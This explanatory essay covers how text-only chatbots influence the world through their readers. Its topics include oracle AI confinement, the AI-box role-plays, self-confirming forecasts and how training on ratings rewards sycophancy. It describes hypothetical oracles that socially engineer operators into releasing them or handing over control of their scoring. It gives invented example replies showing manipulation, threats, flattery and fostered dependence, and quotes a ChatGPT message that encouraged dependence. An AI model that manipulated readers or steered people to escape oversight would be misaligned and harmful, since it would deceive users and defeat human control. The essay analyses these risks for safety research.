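# How Chat-Only AI Systems Affect the World Through Their Users

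## What a text-only chatbot can act on, and why chat is called low-stakes

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train the model further until its continuations read as helpful answers. Chatbots became a mass product when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By April 2025, some 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a TED conference conversation transcribed in The Singju Post's *OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI Safety and Power* (2025). People ask chatbots for recipes, legal letters and advice on whether to leave a marriage, and some talk to them at night with no task in mind.

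Many assistants can now search the web, run programs or send email, but a chat-only system can only write text for a person to read. It has no tools, runs no code and holds no accounts of its own. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of AI agents, similarly distinguishes early chatbots, which kept nothing from one conversation to the next, from current assistants with both memory and tools. But a chatbot without tools is still chat-only even if it remembers a user for years, and it is probably more influential than one that forgets. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists retaining user-specific information among the features that can make a model more persuasive.

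### From prompt to act

Textbooks describe an AI agent as something that takes in its surroundings through sensors and changes them through actuators. In a robot arm, the actuators are motors. A chat-only system has no motors, but its text serves as an indirect actuator. The text changes something only if somebody reads it, and what it changes depends on the reader.

For example, a tenant whose landlord has kept half of her deposit might describe the dispute to a chatbot and ask for help with a letter. The chatbot replies that the deduction looks unlawful and drafts a stern letter with a fourteen-day deadline. The tenant, who had been annoyed and unsure of her ground, is now fairly confident that the law is on her side, and she sends the letter. The landlord may return the money or decline to renew her lease, and the chatbot could not have caused either outcome without her. She may then click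 a thumbs-up under the reply, which the developer can use in training later models. Or she may come back the next day to report that the landlord is furious, so that the consequences of the first reply become part of the next prompt.

She probably gives the thumbs-up as soon as she finishes reading. The letter hasn't gone out yet, so she is rating how the advice felt without knowing whether it worked.

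A chatbot can sometimes affect what happens while hardly changing the user's mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that once a user has decided to do something and asks an assistant to carry it out, the reply can determine whether the act happens and what the finished text does. The tenant, for example, had already decided to write, but the chatbot supplied the fourteen-day deadline.

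*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), a study of how artificial agents could learn language from its social consequences, accepts that a chatbot's answer can change a user's conduct but calls the influence one-way, because the user's response does not produce lasting changes in the same model. It contrasts this with a news recommender that records which stories people click and updates its later recommendations. The contrast is fair for a single conversation but weaker over the life of a product, since developers do train on ratings, though later and in bulk.

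Whether a reply is harmful therefore depends partly on factors outside the reply. In a footnote to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) say more generally that harms usually do not follow immediately from an AI's outputs but depend on how the system interacts with its surroundings, so safety is a property of outcomes.

### The low-stakes premise

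The low-stakes premise is the claim that no chatbot reply can do much damage, because a person stands between the text and any action. The strongest argument for it is roughly as follows. A chat-only system cannot delete a file or move money. A person reads what it writes before acting on it, and she can use her own judgement, check it, ask a friend or ignore it, as people ignore most of what they read. Any one reply is a tiny part of her life. If a model gives bad advice of some kind, users complain, the developer finds out, and the next version is better. By contrast, an agent with access to a bank account can empty it before the owner notices.

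Every step of this argument holds for most conversations, but hardly anyone defends the whole of it in print. OpenAI comes closest. *Planning for AGI and beyond* recommends releasing successively stronger systems partly so that people can work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". Altman used the same words at TED to explain why OpenAI learns safety by deploying its systems and collecting feedback. He added that when an AI has access to a user's computer and makes a mistake, "it's much higher stakes". Both statements compare the present with a future of more powerful AI, and neither amounts to a claim that chat is harmless. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that a misaligned AI might "influence humans to take actions they would otherwise not", which requires no tools.

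In other work, the premise that chat is low-stakes is mostly implicit in comparisons with agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) observes that more autonomy leaves users fewer opportunities to step in before an action takes effect. This is true, but it makes chat look safe by default. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) sorts AI agents by function, autonomy, operating environment and authority to act, with no separate axis for influence over the reader. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) grades the stakes of 250,000 conversations by irreversibility, external visibility and impact, and its instructions give casual chat and "pure Q&A with no deliverable" as examples of conversations without clear stakes. That is sensible for a study of work, but a conversation with a confidant can have stakes without producing a deliverable.

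According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a current assistant assesses what a consequential tool call would cause before making it. The older stateless chatbot screens its replies, for instance by refusing dangerous requests, but that screening does not predict what a reply would cause outside the conversation.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) offers a more explicit theory of the difference. It argues that harm in chat is in the model's output, so a model can learn to recognize and refuse it, while harm from agents lies in a mismatch between the authority an action exercises and the authority the user granted. The account of agents is persuasive. The account of chat works for instructions for making a weapon, but it fails for ordinary advice, because the same text can help one reader and harm another. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI that persuades people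 to count calories, which can help one reader reach a healthy weight and harm another who was already underweight.

Matthew Raine, whose family has sued OpenAI over the suicide of his 16-year-old son Adam, challenged Altman's phrase more bluntly. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, his September 2025 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Raine (2025) pointed out that Altman had given the talk on the day Adam died, and asked, "low stakes for who?" Raine gives a litigant's account of the case, but his question is valid either way, because stakes that are low on average can still be high for some people.

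### Christiano's low-stakes setting

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave "low-stakes" an exact meaning so that he could study how to give an AI a good objective without also having to guarantee that it never fails in an unfamiliar situation. He was not trying to defend chatbots. Informally, the stakes are low when no small group of decisions matters much. Only average behaviour counts, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This excludes any AI that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from human control.

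For the formal version, suppose that the AI receives inputs *x*₁, …, *x*_T and produces outputs *y*₁, …, *y*_T. Let *U*_t(*y*) be the expected utility if the AI gives output *y* at step *t* and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. Two quantities describe the danger:

- ρ bounds the difference *U*_t(*y*) − *U*_t(*y*′) between any two outputs, so it is the most that a single decision can cost.
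- *k* is the latency: developers can train the system on everything up to step *t* before it has to make decision *t* + *k*.

The goal is to lose, in comparison with an aligned model, no more than

total loss ≤ *C* · ρ · *k* · √*T*

where *C* is a constant. The square root carries the good news. If the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, the permitted loss grows only tenfold, so the loss per decision shrinks towards zero. The system makes mistakes, learns from them, and their cost fades into the average. Christiano borrows this reasoning from the theory of online learning, where the guarantee holds for convex problems, those in which training cannot settle on a merely local optimum. Neural networks are not like that, and he offers only heuristic reasons to expect a similar result for them.

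The bound is informative only when ρ*k*, the damage that can occur before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake. Chat meets this condition less easily than one might expect. The worst-case damage ρ is a maximum, so harmless replies do not lower it, however many there are. And *k* counts decisions rather than days, so with 500 million people using a chatbot every week, a fault that takes a week to correct spans at least half a billion replies. Even so, Christiano's definition compares damage with the total value at stake, so a deployment can be low-stakes and still ruin particular lives, and the definition does not address Raine's question.

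Another difficulty is that nobody can compute *U*, the true value of an output, and the tenant's thumbs-up is a poor substitute for it. Christiano concedes that for some decisions the relevant facts become known only years later.

He thinks a low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. AI could still cause huge trouble there if people did not understand what it was doing, and the situation could "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Small shifts in what many people believe seem to fit that description well.

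### Three claims that the premise runs together

The everyday premise that chat is low-stakes contains three claims: that one reply does little harm, that all replies together do little harm, and that somebody would notice serious harm. People tend to accept the three together, though evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Nearly every chatbot reply does little harm by itself, but assessing replies individually can miss harm that builds up over many of them. A person who talks to the same chatbot for months receives thousands of replies, and El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions allow persuasion to proceed in small and sometimes unnoticeable steps, so a reviewer who read the replies one at a time might approve them all.

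Even if each conversation has a small effect, the total could be large, because very large numbers of people talk to the same few models. If a model is slightly biased towards agreeing with its users, that bias is present in every conversation, so the resulting errors don't cancel out as the bad advice of millions of separate friends perhaps does.

The promise of correction depends on the claim that errors will be noticed. If nobody notices an error, retraining never starts, so the latency in Christiano's sense is infinite. Conversations with a chatbot are private, and El-Sayed and colleagues stress that people do not review the vast quantity of them. Raine told the senators that when the family opened Adam's phone, they were looking for bullying or trouble on social media, and had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool.

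Errors in public text are not reliably caught in time either, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* gives a few examples. A bot running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered questions on Reddit for a week before anyone detected it, and readers upvoted its comments, thinking a human had written them. The bot posted by itself, so it was not a chat-only system, but it too worked through readers. Apple's AI announced the result of a darts final before the match was played. Microsoft removed a defamatory Copilot result, but it reappeared three days later.

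### Good behaviour in chat as evidence

The premise also affects how people interpret the record of existing systems. Chatbots have held an enormous number of conversations and have mostly been helpful, which some take as a sign that aligning AI is easier than people once feared. Others reply that the record proves little, because chatbots had no opportunity to do anything terrible. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, an optimistic essay, gives a version of this as the biggest objection to its own view: present AIs don't try to take over because they aren't yet capable of it. An early sceptical post, *ChatGPT's "fuzzy alignment" isn't evidence of AGI alignment*, adds that people who want a stronger system to do drastic things might have to remove, one after another, the safeguards that work together in a chatbot.

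People confuse two reasons for discounting the record from chat. One is that chat differs from agentic work, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare models answering short questions with the same models inside a scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and memory, and find that the inputs, available actions, feedback and internal processing all differ. In studies they review, models that usually refuse harmful requests as plain text often carry them out as agents. In another study, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary, and most of their criticism concerns questionnaires about hypothetical scenarios, which are a small part of chat.

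The other reason is that nothing was at stake, which holds only if chat is low-stakes. If readers act on what they read, a chatbot has had chances to do harm every day since its release, and its record, good and bad, should count for more. When asked about departures from OpenAI's safety staff, Altman pointed to the company's "safety track record", and shortly afterwards in the same conversation he described the stakes so far as relatively low. The two statements are compatible, but lower stakes make the track record weaker evidence of safety.

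### Kinds of influence

A chatbot's replies can influence a reader in different ways, and the usual terms for these overlap. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use "persuasion" for any influence that shapes a belief or an action and that a person could in theory resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which works through facts and sound reasons, and manipulation. They define an output as manipulative if it is likely to change a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making in the process. This definition doesn't depend on whether a model intends anything.

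Suppose that the tenant is still hesitating over her letter. The replies below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (here rational) | Influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does | "Your lease gives him thirty days to list deductions and he took sixty. That's a good reason to write." |
| Manipulation | Persuasion that gets around or weakens the person's reasoning | "Every other tenant in the building would have written by now. Let this go and he'll take the lot next time." |
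| Coercion | Pressure through threats, against the person's will | "Send it tonight, or I'll tell your employer what you said about him." |
| Sycophancy | Agreement, flattery or validation at the expense of accuracy or good advice | "You're right, he's a thief, and your letter is perfect." (Her lease allows the deduction.) |
| Emotional dependence | Attachment so strong that the user is distressed without the chatbot or neglects other people for it | "Why ring your sister? I know the whole story already, and I'm always awake." |

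A chat-only system cannot contact anyone's employer, so the threat in the table works only if the tenant believes the system can. Although the threat takes the form of coercion, it relies on deception, the planting of false beliefs, which is a kind of manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues likewise list threats among manipulative strategies, and they say current AI cannot physically coerce people.

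Sycophancy does not have to change the reader's mind. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* uses the word broadly, to mean agreeing with, flattering or validating users. El-Sayed and colleagues define it more narrowly, as adjusting a response to the user's view whether or not that view is correct. They classify it as a source of trust and rapport, which makes later persuasion easier.

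Emotional dependence, unlike the other four, is a condition of the reader, so a single reply can only encourage it. Raine quoted a message in which ChatGPT told his son that the son's brother had met only the version of him that he let people see. The message ended, "Still listening. Still your friend." *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) puts outputs like this, which draw users into prolonged or repeated use, in a separate category from those that shape what users believe and those that steer their choices.

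Manipulation can do harm even when the result is good, because it bypasses the person's own judgement. El-Sayed and colleagues call this process harm, and they call harm from the result outcome harm. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm, as when good arguments convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal that contains an allergen nobody knew about. They admit that rational and manipulative persuasion are hard to separate in practice, because a fitness coach may cite solid medical evidence and shame the client about his body in the same session. In research cited by *When History Overrides Intent*, users mistook some manipulative chatbot behaviours for ordinary help.

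## The older argument that an oracle's answers steer its operators

Years before computers could hold a useful conversation, writers on AI risk asked whether a machine that could only converse would be safe. They had in mind a system far more intelligent than its makers, questioned by a few operators who knew it might be dangerous. The fullest early treatment is *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which defines an oracle as an AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions, and examines how much safety this restriction provides.

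### Confinement and the people who read the answers

The case for an oracle starts from the premise that there is no strong reason to think AI must stop at the human level. A system well above that level would have great power to direct the future, and its goals might be flawed. Giving an AI the right goals had turned out to be considerably harder than people expected. An oracle is a fallback. If engineers cannot be sure of an AI's goals, they can at least limit what it can do.

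Suppose engineers completely isolate an oracle in a sealed room, with no network connection or robot arm and with the power switch outside. Someone must still see its answers, or the oracle is useless. The engineers can limit the length of an answer and choose who receives it, but the machine determines the content, however secure the room is.

The rest of the argument is about the operators, who make mistakes and may be in a hurry, perhaps because a rival laboratory also has an oracle or because people are dying of the disease they want to cure. They are also vulnerable to social engineering, which in computer security means getting past a system by manipulating the people who run it. For example, an intruder who can't guess a password calls the help desk, says she is a new employee with a deadline in an hour, and often gets one. An oracle that was very good at social engineering could get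 its operators to release it or carry out its plans outside, without having to break out itself.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an oracle is probably safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. Like the chatbot that drafted the tenant's letter, an oracle acts only through its reader, but the worry here is that a single answer could lead to a disaster for everyone. In that case Christiano's ρ, the most harm that one decision can do, would be enormous, and retraining the oracle afterward would not help.

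*Thinking inside the box* therefore recommends restricting the conversation as well as confining the machine. Operators should ask narrow questions and avoid long conversations without a definite purpose, in which the oracle could learn what influences them and try one approach after another. They should allow only a few possible answers, to leave little room for a message they did not request. After each answer, they should reset the machine to its earlier state so that it cannot adjust its next answer to their reaction.

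According to the paper, these rules do not stop an oracle from steering its operators. Even an oracle that may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" can steer research with "undetermined". For example, a laboratory that asks whether a compound is toxic and is told "undetermined" might spend the next two years finding out, or might drop the compound and study another. If the oracle could predict which the laboratory would do, it would have some control over the laboratory's work, and nobody reading the answer would see anything wrong with it.

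Short answers also add up. Twenty yes-or-no replies are enough to pick out one item from a list of a million, and a thousand can spell out a sentence or two. Some people have argued from this that an oracle limited to yes and no could eventually dictate an entire program to trusting operators. That scenario is open to the fair objection that operators would have to ask for the program bit by bit, which they have no reason to do. Still, a long series of sensible questions leaves a record that operators read as a whole, and they remember the answers even after a reset wipes the machine's memory.

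### The AI-box role-plays

People who first hear this argument often say they would simply refuse to release the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, heard this so often that in 2002 he offered to test it. He would play the AI, and the other person would play a gatekeeper who alone could release it. They would talk over a private text channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay if the gatekeeper didn't release him. He played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both released him.

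Yudkowsky afterwards wrote down a protocol. The player acting as the AI may lie and promise anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time but may resist in any way, including by logic, stubbornness or dropping out of character. The gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily, so being tricked into typing the words of release does not count. Neither player may reveal what they said, because Yudkowsky thinks sceptics who read the winning argument would say it would never have worked on them, and they cannot reassure themselves this way if they don't know the argument.

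Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders also cannot check the result or tell whether the gatekeeper was frightened, moved by an argument about ethics, or persuaded that a surprising outcome would be good publicity for AI safety. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". There are also few of them. He later played three more games for larger sums, won one, lost two and stopped, with a total of three wins in five games. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage describes winning a game, playing two more opponents to find out whether the win was due to skill or luck, and losing to both.

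The game makes winning easier for the AI's player than it would be for a real system in some ways, and harder in others. The gatekeeper knows that no dangerous machine will get loose, so he has little more to lose than ten dollars and some pride. The protocol also lets the AI's player decide the outcome of any test the gatekeeper proposes, so if the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer and the AI's player supplies one, it works. But the AI's player is only human, and the gatekeeper has announced in advance that he will not yield. A real system also might not need to be released if its operators were willing to build a device from its blueprint, which the protocol explicitly does not count as a win.

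The games are best read as a reply to one strong claim, that no text could make a resolute person open the box. If the reports are honest, the claim is false, because a few people of ordinary ability have sometimes persuaded the other player to open it. The games don't provide a useful estimate of how often this would happen with trained staff, real consequences and colleagues to consult. Chat products raise a different question, since their users haven't resolved to distrust the chatbot and there is nothing to let out.

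### Oracles with goals, and oracles scored only on accuracy

The role-plays assume a machine that wants its freedom, but the argument doesn't depend on exactly that assumption. An oracle's answers could come to steer people in two different ways.

An oracle might have a goal about the world, though not necessarily a sinister one. Suppose its developers record a high score for each good answer, and the trained system ends up pursuing high scores for as long as possible. It could then raise its scores by getting operators to ask easier questions, give it more computing power or, most effectively, hand over control of the scoring. Correct answers would also help, since they build trust that the oracle would later exploit. In this case the oracle would be using its answers to pursue its goal, and the danger grows with its skill at planning and persuasion.

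Alternatively, an oracle might aim only to answer the question accurately. This aim has its own problem if the answer can affect the thing it describes. In later work with Xavier O'Rorke, Stuart Armstrong illustrated the problem with a forecast of a company's profit.

Let *b* be the profit the company would make if nobody read the forecast, and let *x* be the forecast that the oracle publishes. Investors and staff respond to good news, so that

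profit = 0.7*b* + 0.6*x*

Take a baseline *b* of 6. If the oracle publishes 6, which would have been right had nobody read it, the profit comes out at 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, and the forecast is too low. If it publishes 7.8, the profit is 8.88, and the forecast is too low again. An accurate public forecast has to equal the profit that it brings about:

*x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, so 0.4*x* = 4.2 and *x* = 10.5

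The only accurate forecast is 10.5, which is 75 per cent above what the company would have earned without a forecast. Any other number becomes wrong once people read it. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point, and a forecast of this kind is a self-confirming prediction. By publishing it, the oracle raises the company's profit by more than most managers could, without lying.

An auditor would have trouble finding a problem, because the forecast of 10.5 matches the profit of 10.5. Accuracy checks catch false advice, but here the oracle's influence makes its advice true.

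This does not require an oracle that plans, either. Suppose a simple program forecasts each year's profit by repeating last year's, and the baseline stays at 6. Its forecasts run 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on, with the gap to 10.5 shrinking by two fifths each time. They approach the same figure even though the program has no model of investors and no preference for high profits.

An oracle's influence is not always as welcome as a rise in profit, and there can be more than one fixed point. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, with her investors reading the answer too. A forecast of 0.1 would put investors off and a forecast of 0.9 would attract them, and either would prove accurate. So would 0.8, but a slightly different number would set off a slide towards one of the others. Since all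 three would be accurate, the oracle needs another rule to choose between them. Whatever rule it uses, it makes a decision about her company that she never asked it to make. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to bend that rule towards outcomes it favours.

The usual ways of scoring forecasts can make matters worse. A scoring rule is "proper" if a forecaster who cannot affect the event does best by reporting what she believes. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, find that such rules often fail to reward the self-confirming answer when the forecaster can affect the event.

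Suppose, for example, that the chance of a run on a bank is 0.3 + 0.6*p*, where *p* is the probability that the oracle announces. The self-confirming answer is 0.75, because announcing it makes the chance 0.75. If developers penalise the oracle by the squared difference between *p* and what happens (1 for a run, 0 for none), this honest answer has an expected penalty of about 0.19. If the oracle instead announces that a run is certain, depositors panic and the true chance rises to 0.9. The announcement is false, but its expected penalty is only 0.10, because a nearly certain event is easier to forecast. An oracle that optimised this score would push the world towards predictable outcomes, including bad ones.

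Oesterheld and colleagues also study procedures that repeatedly refit a forecaster to the outcomes it has just influenced. These procedures end at or near fixed points, much as the simple profit program does. So the kind of training affects whether a system tends to produce false but convenient forecasts or self-confirming ones, and both kinds of forecast influence events.

An AI's forecast can influence people even if the AI is not a good forecaster. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes experiments in which the mere presence of an AI's prediction about their own behaviour led some people to give up a guaranteed reward, although there was no real predictive ability behind it. A human expert's prediction had an even stronger effect, so people seem to be responding to authority in general rather than to anything specific to AI.

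### Two remedies and what they cost

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed two designs meant to remain safe even if the oracle is extremely good at scheming. In both, they tried to arrange the oracle's rewards so that it gains nothing from manipulation.

The counterfactual oracle answers as though nobody will ever read the answer. Each time, a random device decides whether to hide the oracle's output from everyone. If the output stays hidden, an automatic system later compares it with what happened and gives a reward. If people do read the output, the oracle gets nothing, whether it was right or wrong. In symbols,

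reward = *I* · *S*(*x*, *y*)

where *x* is the answer, *y* is the outcome, *S* scores how well they match, and *I* equals 1 if nobody read the answer and 0 otherwise. The oracle cannot know in advance which case it is in. A clever manipulative message can only work on a reader, and whenever there is a reader the reward is zero. Its best policy is to give the most accurate answer for the hidden case, so in the profit example it reports 6.

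The answer is therefore wrong when it matters, since a company that publishes the answer of 6 will earn 7.8. Heitzig's more general objection is that the oracle describes a world in which nobody has read its answer, and anyone who reads it is no longer in that world. The forecast of an eclipse loses no accuracy this way, because forecasts can't affect eclipses, and a forecast of next month's rainfall probably loses little. The loss is severe for the questions on which people most want advice, such as whether a plan will succeed if they adopt it. A warning about an avoidable disaster would still be useful, because readers want to know what will happen if nobody warns them.

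The approach also has practical drawbacks. Operators have to throw away some answers, and they need a way to score those answers without looking at them. This is easy for a share price but hard for a bridge design, unless a computer can test the design by itself. The reward must also depend only on the current question. An oracle rewarded for its total score over many questions could use the answers people do read to make high scores easier to get later.

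A low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a list of answers that its operators write in advance. They leave off anything they would not be willing to receive, so the oracle cannot reply with a persuasive essay or a blueprint with a hidden purpose. With 32 answers on the list, each reply carries at most five bits of information.

The drawback is that the oracle can only tell people something they have already thought of. Operators can get a longer answer by dividing it among several oracles, with one supplying the first five bits and another the next five, but this is safe only if they can check each part before going on. Otherwise each oracle can deliver part of a dangerous message, which the operators then assemble themselves. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions that divide into small pieces with separately checkable answers, a condition that much of mathematics meets but hardly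 any personal advice does.

A short list also doesn't prevent self-confirming predictions. Suppose the company's list contains 6, 8, 10 and 12. Publishing 10 leads to a profit of 10.2, and no other number on the list comes as close to the profit it leads to, so an accurate oracle picks 10 and moves the profit almost as far as before. The restriction limits the oracle's influence to outcomes the operators consider acceptable, which they have to judge in advance.

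Armstrong later compared the designs in a small simulation. An oracle repeatedly named a number between −5 and 5, and the number affected the outcome it was supposed to match. He planted a rigged answer at 2.5 that made the error vanish, to represent some way of hacking the set-up or tricking the human.

- An oracle that could choose among 101 numbers tried them all, found 2.5 and named nothing else from then on.
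- When Armstrong allowed only the eleven whole numbers, the rigged answer was out of reach, and the oracle settled on −2 or −3 with an average squared error of 1.
- The counterfactual oracle, whose output the program erased one time in ten, converged on the correct forecast for the erased case and had no use for the rigged answer.
- An oracle that took no account of its own influence, and just averaged past outcomes, did worst. In 69.3 per cent of 1,000 runs it settled on a self-confirming answer with an average squared error of 16, and in the others it got stuck at the edge of the range.

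He built the rigged answer into the problem, so the simulation doesn't measure how common such answers are. It does show that ignoring influence doesn't protect against it. The oracle that ignored it made smaller errors while still learning than after its answers had stabilized.

More recent proposals try to preserve the usefulness of an answer that people will read. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range instead of a single number. Under fairly mild conditions, the range runs from the unread baseline to the fixed point that a person would reach by asking repeatedly, which in the profit example is 6 to 10.5. Developers set the rule for the range in advance, so the oracle doesn't choose it. But the rule can favour one future over another without anyone intending it. In his worked version of the startup story, the baseline of 0.4 is below the tipping point of 0.8, so the basic rule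 includes the gloomy prediction of 0.1 and omits both hopeful ones. A variant that includes every self-confirming value gives a range of 0.1 to 0.9, which favours neither outcome but is too wide to help the founder much.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that older work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that already had goals. They instead want to train a system that is unlikely to develop any. Their predictor uses a fixed body of data to estimate the probability that statements are true. It may forecast what people will do after reading its answer, but developers never use what happened after an answer to reward or select the predictor. If several self-confirming answers exist, separate software chooses among them by written criteria that outsiders can audit.

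Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare and that training is not biased towards them. The proof does not cover misuse or honest mistakes. Whoever writes the criteria still has influence under this design, but the choice moves from the machine to people who can be held responsible for it, which seems a real improvement.

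### How much the argument assumes

The oldest objection to the oracle argument is that it assumes the machine has goals. It is not obvious why training a language model to write well-rated replies should give it a lasting wish to escape. Defenders answer that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so a capable system with any goal would have a reason to seek it. Bengio and colleagues cite that reasoning with approval, but their own proposal depends on goals coming from training, so that careful training could avoid them. The disagreement is therefore about what goals, if any, a given training process produces, which general arguments about oracles cannot settle.

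The story of the scheming prisoner applies only to a system that has goals about the world. The profit example works without such goals, because it requires only a forecaster whose forecasts people believe and a training process that responds to the results. Ordinary bad advice requires even less, since a chatbot with no goals can change a reader's decision by telling her what she hopes to hear. Most people who worry about chat products today have this kind of case in mind.

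Another objection comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve at some tasks, including persuasion. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. If they are right, controlling an AI is a much more tractable problem than the image of a galactic brain in a box suggests.

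They also criticise the evidence on the other side. In one set of tests, subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim or, at most, give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. Success in such tests is weak evidence that an AI could talk a guard into a dangerous act. This is a good point, and it applies even more to a role-play for ten dollars. However, *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that events have disproved their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. Researchers have since measured the persuasive power of current models directly, so the dispute no longer has to rest on intuitions about hypothetical systems.

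But the oracle argument demands extraordinary skill because the oracle must persuade a wary expert to make one catastrophic decision, against her training and her declared intention. Among a chat product's hundreds of millions of readers, some will be lonely, ill, frightened or already close to a bad decision, and persuading them may take no more skill than an ordinary flatterer has. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction does not cover most of these cases, because people who follow bad advice usually think it serves their interests.

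### The 2012 rules beside ordinary chat products

Ordinary chat products break nearly all the rules in *Thinking inside the box*. The rules suit a superintelligence that might be plotting, which today's chatbots are not, and a chatbot that followed them would be nearly useless for drafting a letter or explaining a diagnosis. Microsoft did adopt something like the rule against long conversations in 2023, when it limited the length of chats with Bing. Even so, the rules target the features that most help text influence a reader, and companies now sell several of those features as improvements.

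| Oracle rule or assumption (2012) | Ordinary chat product |
|---|---|
| Operators ask narrow questions | Users raise any subject, including their health and their marriages |
| No long conversations without a definite purpose | A conversation can go on for hours and need not have a purpose |
| Few possible answers | Free text, apart from what the developer's safeguards block |
| A reset after each answer | The model sees the earlier conversation, and many products also remember past ones |
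| Operators know that the system may be dangerous | One reader, usually untrained and often alone |

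## How training on human approval rewards influence over the reader

The argument about oracles doesn't show what a particular training process teaches a model. Most chatbots are trained partly on people's reactions to their replies. Armstrong and O'Rorke designed an oracle that could receive a reward only when nobody read its answer. Training on users' ratings does the reverse, because a reply is rewarded only after someone has read and rated it.

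### From a rating to a changed model

Developers start with a network that predicts text and train it on examples of good answers until it writes passable ones itself. Then they use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, where the rewards can be based on human feedback.

1. The developer gives the model a prompt, such as the tenant's account of her deposit, and collects several replies. They differ because the model chooses each word partly at random.
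2. People rate the replies. A paid rater may pick the better of two, or a user may click a thumbs-up.
3. People cannot rate millions of replies, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their ratings.
4. The chatbot writes new replies and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

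The cycle repeats many times, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar loop for ChatGPT that combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weight of these signals shapes the resulting model.

Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the reply and *h* for the reader's reaction. Training on reactions tries to maximise

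*J* = E[*R*(*h*)]

where *R*(*h*) is the reward that the developer attaches to a reaction, say 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for anything else. The average runs over prompts, over the replies the model gives to them, and over readers' reactions to those replies. The quality of the reply appears nowhere in the formula. It counts only as far as it affects *h*.

### Two ways to raise a rating

Suppose the tenant would give a plain draft of her letter 6 out of 10. A second draft cites the clause in her lease that supports her, and she gives it 8. A third has the same text as the plain one, but the chatbot introduces it by telling her that she is obviously in the right and that most people would have lost patience weeks ago. In that mood she gives it 8 too. Roughly,

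rating = worth of the reply + effect of the reply on the reader's judgement

so the second draft scores 8 + 0 and the third 6 + 2. The algorithm receives only the total. In the simplest version, the adjustment after each reply is

adjustment = step size × *R*(*h*) × (the direction that makes *y* more likely)

and two replies with the same rating get the same push.

A reply can change the reader for the better. If it teaches the tenant some housing law, she may rightly rate it higher because she now understands her position. But the rating does not record whether the reply changed her for better or worse.

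This can happen without the model having a plan or a wish. By chance, one reply is slightly warmer or more flattering than the others, a reader likes it, and the next version of the model writes that way a little more often. The forecasting program that only repeated last year's profit also changed the company's earnings without intending to.

How far this goes depends on what raters prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work it out for an idealised case ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). When raters compare replies in pairs, developers usually assume that

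P(rater prefers *y* to *y*′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)))

where *r* is the reward model's score. Training with the penalty for drift then leads to

new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × e^(β*r*(*y*))

where β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward.

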